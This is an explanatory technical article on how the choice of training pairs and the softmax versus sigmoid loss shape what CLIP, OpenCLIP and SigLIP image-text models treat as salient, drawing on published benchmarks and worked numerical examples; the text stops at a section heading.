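# How training data and loss function shape what CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP treat as salient

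## The three models and how to tell what a model treats as salient

CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP are families of neural networks that score how well text fits an image. OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of it by LAION, a community of open-source researchers, and SigLIP is a variant that Google published in 2023. Each model learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. A user can write any set of categories in ordinary words, and the model will sort images into them.

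The models often put the same picture in different categories. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) compares a small OpenAI checkpoint (a released set of trained model weights) with one that Cherti's group trained. The two had the same architecture and the same kind of training loss, and each had processed about 13 billion image-caption pairs, counting repeats. They differed in their training data. OpenAI used 400 million pairs that it has not released, and Cherti's group used LAION-400M, a public set of about the same size. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of objects and animals, the two were nearly level, at 63.35% correct for OpenAI's checkpoint and 62.94% for the LAION one. On Stanford Cars, which tests recognition of 196 car models, OpenAI's checkpoint scored 59.73% and the LAION one 79.24%. That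 test has 8,041 photographs, so the two must have given different answers on at least 1,500 of them. OpenAI's checkpoint did better on handwritten digits, scoring 48.25% to the LAION checkpoint's 37.44%.

An image feature is salient for a model when it strongly changes the model's score for some text. The features that distinguish one car model from another evidently do so more reliably in the LAION checkpoint. This difference could come from the training data, since a model can only learn to connect features with words that its captions contain. It cannot come from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, because both checkpoints used the softmax loss of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which makes each caption compete with the others in its batch (the group of pairs processed in one training step). The loss could also contribute to differences in comparisons with SigLIP, which uses a sigmoid loss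 that treats every image-caption pair separately.

These differences matter outside the benchmarks because many other systems use these encoders. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among their uses. The encoders are also used in chat systems that accept pictures, such as LLaVA. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA as a frozen CLIP image encoder connected to a language model. The language model receives information about the picture only through that encoder.

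### Two encoders and one score

The design these models share comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a separate text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. In most versions the image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. A checkpoint's name gives the model's size and the width of its patches in pixels. For example, ViT-B/32 is a "base" model that cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches and produces vectors of 512 numbers. ViT-L/14 is a "large" model that cuts the same picture into 256 patches and produces vectors of 768 numbers.

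The model then scales both vectors to length one and multiplies them together, number by number, adding up the products. For an image I and a text T, with image encoder f and text encoder g, the score is

s(I, T) = x · y, where x = f(I) / ‖f(I)‖ and y = g(T) / ‖g(T)‖.

All three models compare an image with a caption by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. The vectors are scaled to unit length, so only their direction matters. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors for an image and its own caption point in similar directions and those for mismatched pairs point in different ones.

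The two encoders do not interact before that final multiplication, so an image gets the same vector whether the text is "a photo of a truck" or "a photo of a criminal". When two checkpoints give different results for the same picture, the difference may come from the image vector, which may encode some detail more weakly in one checkpoint, or from the text vector, which may represent the same word differently. The score alone does not show which vector is responsible. A cosine of 0.25 also does not mean the same thing in two checkpoints, so researchers compare models by their rankings and error rates.

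### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification means choosing among written labels for an image with no further training. The user puts each category name into a short text, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each text into a vector. The model picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a learned scale, capped at 100, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each of those values by their sum.

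Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a white coat holding a cat. The scores below are invented, with the scale set to 100. The first list of labels contains vet, cat and dog; the second replaces vet with hospital.

| Label | Cosine similarity | Share, first list | Share, second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a vet | 0.29 | 88.1% | not offered |
| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 11.9% | 95.2% |
| a photo of a hospital | 0.24 | not offered | 4.7% |
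| a photo of a dog | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The answer changes from "vet" to "cat" although the picture, the model and the score for "cat" all stay the same. The percentages also exaggerate small differences, turning a similarity gap of 0.02 into 88% against 12%. The 95% for "cat" means only that "cat" scored higher than "hospital" and "dog". One label would still get the highest percentage even if none of them fitted the picture.

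*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) found this effect in real data. The researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 face photographs from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age. The categories were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels such as "thief", and four non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP put 29.5% of the people aged 10 to 19 in a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child", that share fell to 14.7%. For people over 70, it fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%. About half of the crime-related and non-human classifications in the 10 to 19 group therefore depended on the lack of a better-fitting label.

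The wording given to the text encoder also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one category for construction cranes and another for the birds, and that "boxer", a dog breed in a test of pet photographs, could just as well mean an athlete when there is no context. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. A fair comparison between two checkpoints therefore has to use the same labels and templates for both.

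### Category, attribution and feature

Researchers who ask what a model treats as salient may be measuring any of three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

People often use "salient" to mean the category the model chooses. Zero-shot accuracy on a test with known answers measures this, as do the car and digit scores above. Counting which wrong labels the model chooses is more informative, because two checkpoints with equal accuracy can make quite different mistakes.

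Other tests measure attribution, a quality or role that the model assigns to whoever or whatever is in the picture, such as "criminal" or "trustworthy". No such label is correct for a face, so these tests compare groups of people instead of measuring accuracy. One method is the forced choice that Agarwal's team used. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) searches in the other direction, taking the text vector for a word, retrieving the 100 FairFace images closest to it, and checking who is in them. The two methods can disagree. A word may score lower than some other label on every face, and so never be selected in a forced choice, while its 100 nearest faces still come mostly from one group.

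A further method dispenses with both labels and retrieval and works from the vectors directly. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, applied it to 131 models. For each picture or word w, they take its average cosine similarity with a set of pleasant items, A, and subtract its average similarity with a set of unpleasant items, B. Call the result s(w, A, B). For two groups X and Y, the effect size is

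d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A positive d means that group X lies closer to the pleasant items than group Y does. The measure is easier to compare across models because it does not depend on which competing labels a user offers. But it describes distances, and a difference in distance may not change any decision.

The remaining meaning of "salient" is the image region or feature that the score depends on. A checkpoint might correctly label a portrait "doctor" because of a stethoscope or because of the sitter's sex, and the label alone doesn't show which. Finding out requires changing the picture or tracing the score back to parts of it. UrbanCars, one of the tests that Sarridis and colleagues ran, uses the first method. Its images show a car pasted onto an urban or country background next to a second object, such as a traffic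 light or a cow, and the model has to classify the car as an urban or country type. Two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups of images. A model whose scores depended only on the car should do about equally well on every background, so the key measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Heatmaps use the second method, marking which regions of a picture raised or lowered its score for a given text.

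A model can classify categories accurately and still be misled by irrelevant features. Sarridis's team tested a SigLIP checkpoint and a SigLIP 2 checkpoint with image encoders of about the same size and the same input resolution. SigLIP scored 83.1% on ImageNet and SigLIP 2 scored 84.2%. On the worst UrbanCars group, SigLIP scored 86.4% and SigLIP 2 scored 48.8%, which is no better than guessing because the task has only two answers. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would have picked SigLIP 2, even though a misleading scene can cause it to misclassify the car. The test shows that something other than the car affects the score, but it doesn't locate the pixels responsible.

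### What differs between the released models

OpenCLIP is a code library that provides models from many developers. All 194 checkpoints in the study by Sarridis's team came from it, including 11 SigLIP and 15 SigLIP 2 models. "OpenCLIP" is also the usual name for the models that LAION and its partners trained on LAION data, and Sony and colleagues use it this way. Ghate and colleagues count the groups separately, with nine models from OpenAI, 29 from Cherti's LAION experiments and 93 others from the OpenCLIP project. If a paper reports results for "OpenCLIP" without naming the checkpoint, readers can't tell which data the model was trained on, and they may not be able to tell which loss was used.

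The OpenCLIP column in the table below covers the LAION models. The other columns follow the developers' own accounts: Radford's for CLIP, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) for SigLIP, and *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) for its successor. "Examples seen" counts every pair processed in training, including repeats. The tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary.

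| | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | LAION and academic partners | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Date | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | February 2025 |
| Corpus | OpenAI's corpus, 400 million pairs, private | LAION sets of 80 million to 2.3 billion pairs, public | English pairs from WebLI, private | WebLI, 90% from English pages, filtered against social bias |
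| Loss | Softmax | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid plus captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction |
| Batch size | 32,768 | About 33,000 to 90,000 | About 32,000 | About 32,000 |
| Examples seen | About 13 billion | 3, 13 or 34 billion | 40 billion, plus 5 billion when changing resolution | 40 billion |
| Tokeniser vocabulary | 49,152 pieces, lower case | As CLIP | 32,000 pieces | 256,000 pieces, multilingual, lower case |
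| Maximum text length | 76 tokens | As CLIP | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Resolution (pixels) | 224 or, in one case, 336 for the vision transformers; 224 to 448 for the models with a ResNet, an older kind of image encoder | 224 | 224 to 512 | 224 to 512, or variable |

Comparing the released CLIP and SigLIP models doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid loss. At the ViT-B/16 size and 224 pixels, Zhai and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 68.3% for CLIP and 76.2% for SigLIP, but SigLIP also used a different corpus and tokeniser and trained on about three times as many examples. Longer training alone can raise accuracy. When Cherti and colleagues extended the training of a ViT-B/16 on LAION's 2.3 billion pairs from 13 to 34 billion examples, still with the softmax loss, its accuracy rose from 68.13% to 70.22%.

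Isolating the effect of the loss requires a matched comparison, meaning one between models that, as far as is known, differ in only one factor. Zhai's team made one by training a softmax model on WebLI with the same architecture as their sigmoid model. With each loss at its best batch size, the sigmoid model performed only slightly better. Those runs were shorter than the one behind the released SigLIP, but they suggest that most of the 7.9 points came from something other than the loss.

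Comparing CLIP with OpenCLIP at 13 billion examples comes closer to isolating the effect of the corpus. The architecture and loss are the same, and the main known difference in training is that many of the LAION runs used larger batches. Cherti's group trained LAION models at both small and large batch sizes and found that ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while two runs with identical settings differed by 0.4. These checks didn't cover cars, but it would be surprising if batch size explained the gap of almost 20 points there while barely affecting ImageNet accuracy. The corpus is a much more likely cause, as Cherti's group also hypothesizes.

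Many published comparisons change more than one factor. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* compares OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with a ViT-H/14 that was trained on a different corpus, LAION-2B, and has more than six times as many parameters. Tschannen and colleagues kept SigLIP's sigmoid loss and WebLI source for SigLIP 2, but they changed the mix of languages, the filtering and the tokeniser, and added training tasks such as captioning and predicting the features of hidden patches. Any of these changes might explain the drop on UrbanCars, but the sigmoid loss alone cannot, since both models used it.

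## How the training pairs were chosen and what their captions name

The caption paired with a web image is often its alt-text, which is text in the page's code that describes the image for screen-reader users and search engines. Much of it is useless as a description. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text and that 10.9% of those with alt-text had uninformative words such as "blank". *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) gives two examples from its own data, "Certified pre-owned 2018" and "~product.metadata.name~", an unfilled template field. Developers therefore have to select usable pairs, and how they select them affects which subjects a model learns about and which words it learns for them.

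### Query lists with a cap on each entry

Radford and colleagues report that OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The list of queries started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI added two-word phrases whose words occur together unusually often, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The search produced OpenAI's corpus of 400 million pairs. OpenAI did not name the websites it searched, and it had still not released the corpus in June 2026, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

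Outsiders know what this rule does mainly from MetaCLIP, a reconstruction by Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023). In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, they rebuilt the query list and applied it to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their list has 251,465 single words, 100,646 two-word phrases, 86,654 WordNet entries and 61,235 article titles. They had to estimate the cut-offs for phrases and titles because OpenAI had not published them.

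The first step keeps a caption only if it contains at least one entry from the list. About half of the English pairs passed, leaving 1.6 billion. The average caption matched 3.5 entries, for 5.6 billion matches in all. About 16,000 entries, 3.2% of the list, accounted for 94.5% of these matches. The word "of" had 120 million matches and "photo" had 54 million, while 114,000 entries had none.

The second step applies the cap. An entry e with n(e) matches selects each of its pairs with probability 20,000/n(e), or with certainty if it has fewer than 20,000 matches. A pair enters the corpus if at least one of its entries selects it. Its chance of getting in is therefore

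P(kept) = 1 − ∏ (1 − min(1, 20,000 / n(e))),

where the product runs over all the entries that the caption matches. A caption that matched only "photo" and "of" would have about one chance in 1,900. A caption containing even one rare entry always gets in, and it brings its common words along. The cap thus limits how many pairs get in because of the word "photo", but not how many captions contain it.

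The cap shifts the corpus heavily towards rare words. Before the cap, the 16,000 most common entries supplied 5.35 billion matches and all the others about 250 million. Afterwards, the common entries can supply only about 320 million. Xu's team found that the cap alone raised a ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

However, *DINOv2 Meets Text* points out that balancing the words in captions would balance the images only if the captions matched them perfectly. For example, many different product names might accompany similar photographs of shoes on a white background. The paper therefore proposes also grouping the images by appearance and taking a smaller share from the largest groups.

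### LAION's filter and its dependence on CLIP

LAION did not have OpenAI's corpus, so it used the CLIP models that OpenAI had released to judge captions. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of the dataset. The team collected images with alt-text from Common Crawl and removed duplicates, image files under 5 kilobytes and captions shorter than five characters. They then used CLIP to score each image against its own caption and discarded every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by inspecting examples. The finished set has 413 million pairs.

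In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated the process on 50 billion images. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to score English captions, with a threshold of 0.28, and a multilingual version of CLIP to score the rest, with a threshold of 0.26. This removed around 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions and form the subset LAION-2B. Another 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have no clearly detectable language, often because the caption is just the name of a product or place.

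LAION's rule doesn't cap the number of pairs per word, so a subject that is common on the web can stay common in the corpus. This might help explain the LAION checkpoint's large lead on Stanford Cars. Sales sites publish many photographs captioned with a car's make and model. OpenAI's rule allowed at most 20,000 pairs for the name of a car model, while LAION kept every listing that passed its filter. But nobody outside OpenAI can count the cars in its corpus, so this explanation remains untested.

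Even simple rules can remove useful captions. Xu and colleagues point out that a five-character minimum excludes the caption "dog", which may be a good description.

The CLIP filter matters more, because an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION data learns only from pairs that an earlier CLIP model scored above a threshold. Xu's team calls this a form of distilling OpenAI's corpus, because what OpenAI's model learned from its private pairs influences which public pairs the next model learns from. For example, if OpenAI's model never learned to connect a rare bird with its name, a correctly captioned photograph of that bird may score too low to be kept, and the new model then has one fewer chance to learn the connection. A caption that fits one of CLIP's mistaken associations may also pass too easily. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that LAION-5B takes on CLIP's flaws and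 biases. They add that a filter as small as ViT-B/32 probably keeps some badly matched pairs and loses some good ones, but OpenAI had not yet released its larger models when they began.

The filter only determines which pairs are included. The new model then learns from their whole captions, so it does not become a copy of OpenAI's model. For example, a sales listing can pass the filter because OpenAI's model recognises a car, and the new model can still learn from the caption which car it is.

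If CLIP and OpenCLIP make the same mistake, web captions in general may have caused it, or the filter may have passed it from CLIP to OpenCLIP. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models whose data was selected independently. Differences between them are easier to attribute to the rest of the selection process, since the filter tends to make the two models more alike.

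Hong's team measured what such a filter removes by applying CLIP filtering to CommonPool, a large set of image-text pairs from the web, and comparing the data before and after. The filter was more likely to exclude pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to include pairs related to Western countries. Some groups that were already rare in the unfiltered data lost a larger share of their pairs than common groups did. Pairs from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites passed at much higher rates than average. The team used automatic tools to infer who was in the images and texts, so the group labels contain errors. They did not test LAION itself, but they expect similar effects there because LAION used much the same procedure.

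### DataComp, filtering networks and WebLI

CommonPool comes from *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark in which researchers compete to choose the best training data while the model and training procedure stay fixed. The team found about 88 billion image links with alt-text in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. Removing sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion, from which they drew 12.8 billion pairs at random. Smaller versions have 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million pairs. The team also blurred the faces that a detector found, so models trained on this data learned about people largely from pictures with blurred faces. Gadre and colleagues report that blurring had little effect on performance, but their tests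 did not focus mainly on judging faces.

CommonPool does not require captions to fit their images. One filter Gadre's team tried keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) lists the result at the largest scale as 3.8 billion pairs. The cut-off score depends on which model is used. Hong and colleagues give it as 0.281 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.243 for its ViT-L/14. For their best dataset, DataComp-1B, Gadre's team combined their two most promising filters, including the one based on CLIP scores, and kept 1.4 billion pairs. Models trained on it therefore also depend on OpenAI's CLIP.

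A CLIP model that classifies images more accurately is not always a better filter, as Hong's team notes from earlier research. A data filtering network (DFN) is a model trained specifically to select data. Sarridis and colleagues include two corpora, DFN-2B and DFN-5B, for which a DFN scored pairs from large web crawls and kept those it rated highly. The network's training data then influences which pairs it rates highly, much as OpenAI's corpus does for LAION.

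SigLIP's training data comes from WebLI, which Sarridis's team describes as 10 billion image-text pairs from the web in 109 languages. WebLI is the hardest to examine because it is private. Outside researchers can count how often LAION's captions mention a given subject, but they cannot do this for WebLI.

| Corpus | Starting material | Selection rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's corpus | Undisclosed websites | Text contains one of about 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query | 400 million |
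| MetaCLIP | 1.6 billion matching pairs from Common Crawl | Reconstruction of OpenAI's rule | 400 million, with larger versions of 1 and 2.5 billion |
| LAION-400M | Common Crawl | CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B | 50 billion images from Common Crawl | CLIP similarity of at least 0.28 for English and 0.26 for the rest | 5.85 billion, including 2.32 billion in English |
| CommonPool | 88 billion links from Common Crawl | Safety checks and removal of test images, then a random draw | 12.8 billion |
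| DataComp-1B | CommonPool | Two filters together, one using CLIP similarity | 1.4 billion |
| DFN-2B and DFN-5B | Large web crawls | High score from a network trained to filter data | About 2 and 5 billion |
| WebLI | Web pages in 109 languages | SigLIP used the English pairs | About 10 billion before that selection |

### Why models neglect what captions leave out

A selection rule determines which pairs a model learns from, and the captions in those pairs determine which features of the pictures are useful to encode. Suppose many training photographs show cats of different colours, and every caption says "a cat". The image encoder can match these pictures to their captions by detecting cats, and detecting colour as well would not help. If the captions say "a black cat" and "a white cat", the encoder has to represent colour to match each picture to the right caption. This applies to both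 the softmax and the sigmoid loss, since both decrease as the model gets better at matching images with their own captions.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. They treat a picture as the product of a set of meaningful features, such as shape, colour and size, along with irrelevant detail such as camera noise. A caption can fail to pass on a feature in two ways: by leaving it out, or by sometimes getting it wrong, as when it calls a black cat red. In place of CLIP's loss they analyse a simpler quantity,

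L = E‖f(I) − g(T)‖ − ½ [H(f(I)) + H(g(T))],

where f(I) and g(T) are the image and text vectors, E is the average over training pairs and H is entropy, which measures how widely the vectors spread out. Making L small requires image vectors to lie close to their captions' vectors while both kinds spread out as much as possible.

If two pictures differ only in colour and have the same caption, their vectors can both match the caption's vector only if they are equal. An encoder that represented the colour would move them apart and increase the first term. Leaving out a feature that captions reliably name increases L in a different way, because the vectors then spread out less than they could. Under Cai's assumptions, the encoders that minimise L depend only on the features that captions name reliably, and adding more pairs of the same kind does not change this.

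The theorem does not describe a real CLIP model exactly. L may have different minima from the actual loss, and the theorem assumes that vectors have exactly as many numbers as there are reliably named features. A ViT-B/32's vectors have 512 numbers, which leaves room for other information. So Cai's team also trained encoders on artificial captions. One experiment used 460,800 small photographs in which seven factors varied independently. The captions named between one and five of these factors, drawn from the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height and the background colour. After training, the researchers could predict the named factors well from the image vectors, but the omitted ones poorly. When captions named only the colour, lengthening the vector from one number to four did not make the omitted factors much easier to predict. Factors that the captions often got wrong were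 also hard to predict.

The result was different in a second set of computer-generated images, where an object's colour depended partly on its position. When the captions gave the shape and horizontal position but not the colour, the researchers could still partly predict the colour from the resulting vectors. A feature that captions never mention can therefore influence a model's scores if it tends to occur with one that they do mention. Web pictures contain many such relationships, so removing a word from the captions would not guarantee that the model lost the corresponding feature.

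### What LAION captions mention

Real captions don't always name what is in the picture. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) matched ImageNet pictures with the titles, descriptions and tags that originally accompanied them online. The ImageNet category name appeared somewhere in that text for 94% of the pictures, but in the title for only 52%. These figures are probably higher than they would be for web images in general, because ImageNet's creators found candidate pictures by searching for category names.

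Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 visual concepts in the captions of LAION-400M. They divided the concepts into 15 groups and gave each concept a list of synonyms and related expressions. For each concept, they calculated the percentage of captions that mentioned it, and they averaged those percentages within each group. The last column below converts some of these averages into approximate caption counts, assuming 400 million captions in total.

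| Group | Examples | Average share of captions per concept | Approximate number of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | red, brown | 2.16% | 8.6 million |
| Objects | chair, laptop | 1.63% | 6.5 million |
| Photo processing | sepia, tilt-shift | 0.0118% | 47,000 |
| Stereotypes | "gangster look", slacker | 0.0003% | 1,200 |

By this count, the average colour appears in about 7,000 times as many captions as the average stereotype. Even so, most captions name no colour. The group has ten colours, so at most 21.6% of captions can name any of them, although nearly every colour photograph shows at least one. The low figure for colours must therefore largely reflect captions leaving out what the picture shows. For most other groups, a low figure could also mean that few pictures show the concept. Cai's team notes that measuring omission properly would require checking each image for the concept.

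The figure for stereotypes needs careful interpretation because several concepts in that group are phrases, such as "illegal look", that people seldom write in captions. The words "criminal" and "evil" are in a separate group of character traits. Even when a word is rare in captions, a model can still make an attribution with it, since the text encoder produces a vector for any word.

To test whether coverage was related to accuracy, the researchers searched Flickr for each concept's name and removed pictures that looked irrelevant. They then asked two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L/14, to choose among the concepts in each group. Both models did better on frequently mentioned groups, such as animals and objects, than on character traits and emotions. Cai's team warns that this comparison is descriptive. The groups also differ in how common the concepts are,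 how easy they are to see and how well the test labels suit them. For example, elephants are plainly visible in photographs, but "cheaters" usually aren't. The test also had 98 pictures of elephants and only 17 for "cheater". The results therefore fit the theory but don't establish how much of the difference is due to captions.

### How frequency affects accuracy

More direct evidence comes from comparing how often a concept occurs in a corpus with how well models recognise it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They found that steady gains in performance on a concept require exponentially more training examples of it, as Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, summarise the result. In simplified form, if n is the number of examples of a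 concept,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n),

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then adds the same b points. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helps as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, although the second step takes 1,000 times as many new examples.

This gives a reason for OpenAI's cap. Removing nine-tenths of the examples of a very common subject should reduce accuracy on it only slightly, and they can be replaced with examples of rarer subjects, where each one helps more. This works only if the web has such examples, and a cap cannot add pairs for the 114,000 entries that had no matches in MetaCLIP's pool.

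A small dataset whose captions name the right things can compete with a much larger one. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a ViT-B/32 trained on 32.7 million images gathered using a knowledge graph, a database of named things and their relationships. The model scored 79.5% on a test of 200 bird species, compared with 51.8% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but scored about two points lower than OpenAI's model on ImageNet.

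Most pictures show more than one thing, and a model will often encounter combinations that were absent from its training data. Wiedemer's team asked whether each object's individual frequency in training would predict performance on such combinations. They used two standard retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the picture for a caption or the caption for a picture. They looked for 945 nouns in each model's training data and counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They then selected the test examples whose objects had all occurred in training, but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the examples when the model had to find a picture.

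In that task, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When they had to find a caption, they did slightly worse on the new combinations. The researchers could predict success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which for two objects is

f_avg = √(f₁ × f₂).

One rare object lowers this average sharply. If one object occurs in a million training pairs and the other in 100, their geometric mean is 10,000, while their ordinary average is about 500,000. The relationship held for models trained on several corpora, including LAION-400M, and for both vision transformers and the older ResNets. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns about individual objects separately enough to recombine them, and that the rarer object limits how well it can recombine them.

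The researchers' counts cover only physical objects, because the tagging program could not reliably detect actions or styles. They expect similar results for some simple object-attribute combinations, but are less sure about scenes where the model must match each attribute to its object. They did not test judgements such as "trustworthy", because counting matching pictures would first require deciding who looks trustworthy.

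## How the softmax and sigmoid losses work

A batch of n image-caption pairs has n² possible combinations of one image and one caption. CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP all treat the n original pairs as matches and every other combination as a mismatch. A batch of 32,768 pairs has 32,768 matches and about 1.07 billion mismatches. The softmax and sigmoid losses differ in how much each combination counts in training.

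Both formulas below use the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, written sᵢⱼ. The similarity of a matching pair is then sᵢᵢ.

### The softmax loss

CLIP and OpenCLIP minimise

L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( e^(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( e^(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·sⱼᵢ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to image i's own caption out of all n captions in the batch. It has the same form as the percentages in zero-shot classification. The second fraction is the probability that the model assigns to caption i's own image out of all n images. The loss approaches zero as all these probabilities approach 1. Many papers call this loss InfoNCE.

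The scale t is a positive number that the model learns along with its other weights. Papers often give its inverse, the temperature. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, note that CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01, so t rises from about 14 to 100. A larger t magnifies small differences in similarity. If there are only two captions and one has a similarity 0.01 higher than the other, its probability is 54% at t = 14 and 73% at t = 100.

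### The sigmoid loss and its offset

SigLIP minimises

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ · (t·sᵢⱼ + b) ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, t is again a learned scale, and b is a learned offset. The function σ turns the logit, t·sᵢⱼ + b, into the probability that the pair is a match. No term contains a sum over the other captions, so each pair contributes to the loss independently. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a change from "pick the right class" to "rate this pair".

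The offset b compensates for the large number of mismatched pairs. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. Similarities are close to zero at that point, so every pair gets a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is close to the true proportion of matches, 1 in 32,768. With b = 0, every pair would start at a probability of one half, and the first training steps would mostly push images and captions apart. In short test runs by Zhai's team, the model reached 63.0% on ImageNet when b started at −10, 62.0% with no offset and 61.7% when b started at 0.

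The formula in the SigLIP paper subtracts b, while the pseudocode adds it, as above. Only the pseudocode fits b's starting value of −10, because subtracting −10 would make every pair look like a near-certain match.

### One image and three captions

Suppose a batch includes a photograph of a black cat with the caption "a black cat asleep on a sofa". Two other pairs in the batch have the captions "black cat sleeping on the couch" and "a red racing car". The table uses invented similarities, with t = 100 and b = −12. The pull or push is how strongly a training step acts on each similarity. It equals 1 minus the probability for a match, and the probability itself for a mismatch. For softmax, the table covers only the half of the loss that compares captions for a given image.

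| Caption | Similarity | Softmax probability | Softmax effect | Sigmoid probability | Sigmoid effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.14 | 0.73 | pull 0.27 | 0.88 | pull 0.12 |
| Near-duplicate from another pair | 0.13 | 0.27 | push 0.27 | 0.73 | push 0.73 |
| Unrelated | 0.02 | 0.000004 | almost none | 0.00005 | almost none |

Under softmax, the pushes always add up to the pull because the probabilities add up to 1, and here nearly all of the push falls on the near-duplicate. Under sigmoid, the pushes and the pull need not balance. The model already rates both the image's own caption and the near-duplicate as likely matches, so the pull on the caption is weak and the push on the near-duplicate is strong. The overall size of a training step also depends on other settings, so the useful comparison is between pull and push within each loss.

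If a second unrelated caption, also with a similarity of 0.02, replaces the near-duplicate, the softmax probability of the true caption rises to 0.99999, so the softmax loss has almost no gradient. The sigmoid loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.12 on the true caption's logit, because that logit has not changed.

Adding 0.05 to all three original similarities leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on differences between similarities. But under sigmoid, the pull on the true caption drops from 0.12 to 0.001, and the push on the near-duplicate rises from 0.73 to almost 1.

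The softmax loss is thus relative, since the matching caption has to score higher than the others in the batch. The sigmoid loss uses an absolute threshold of −b/t, the similarity at which the logit is zero, which is 0.12 in this example. A match has to score well above this threshold and a mismatch well below it. The threshold can move during training as t and b change, but at any moment it is the same for every pair.

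Real batches contain thousands of other captions, and under softmax their small probabilities add up. If all 32,767 other captions in a batch had a similarity of 0.02, the true caption's softmax probability would be 0.83 and its pull 0.17. The sigmoid pull would still be 0.12 at any batch size. Under softmax, the true caption therefore needs a higher similarity to reach the same probability as the batch grows, and the similarity it needs also depends on which other captions are in the batch.

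### What the losses might do with close distinctions and false negatives

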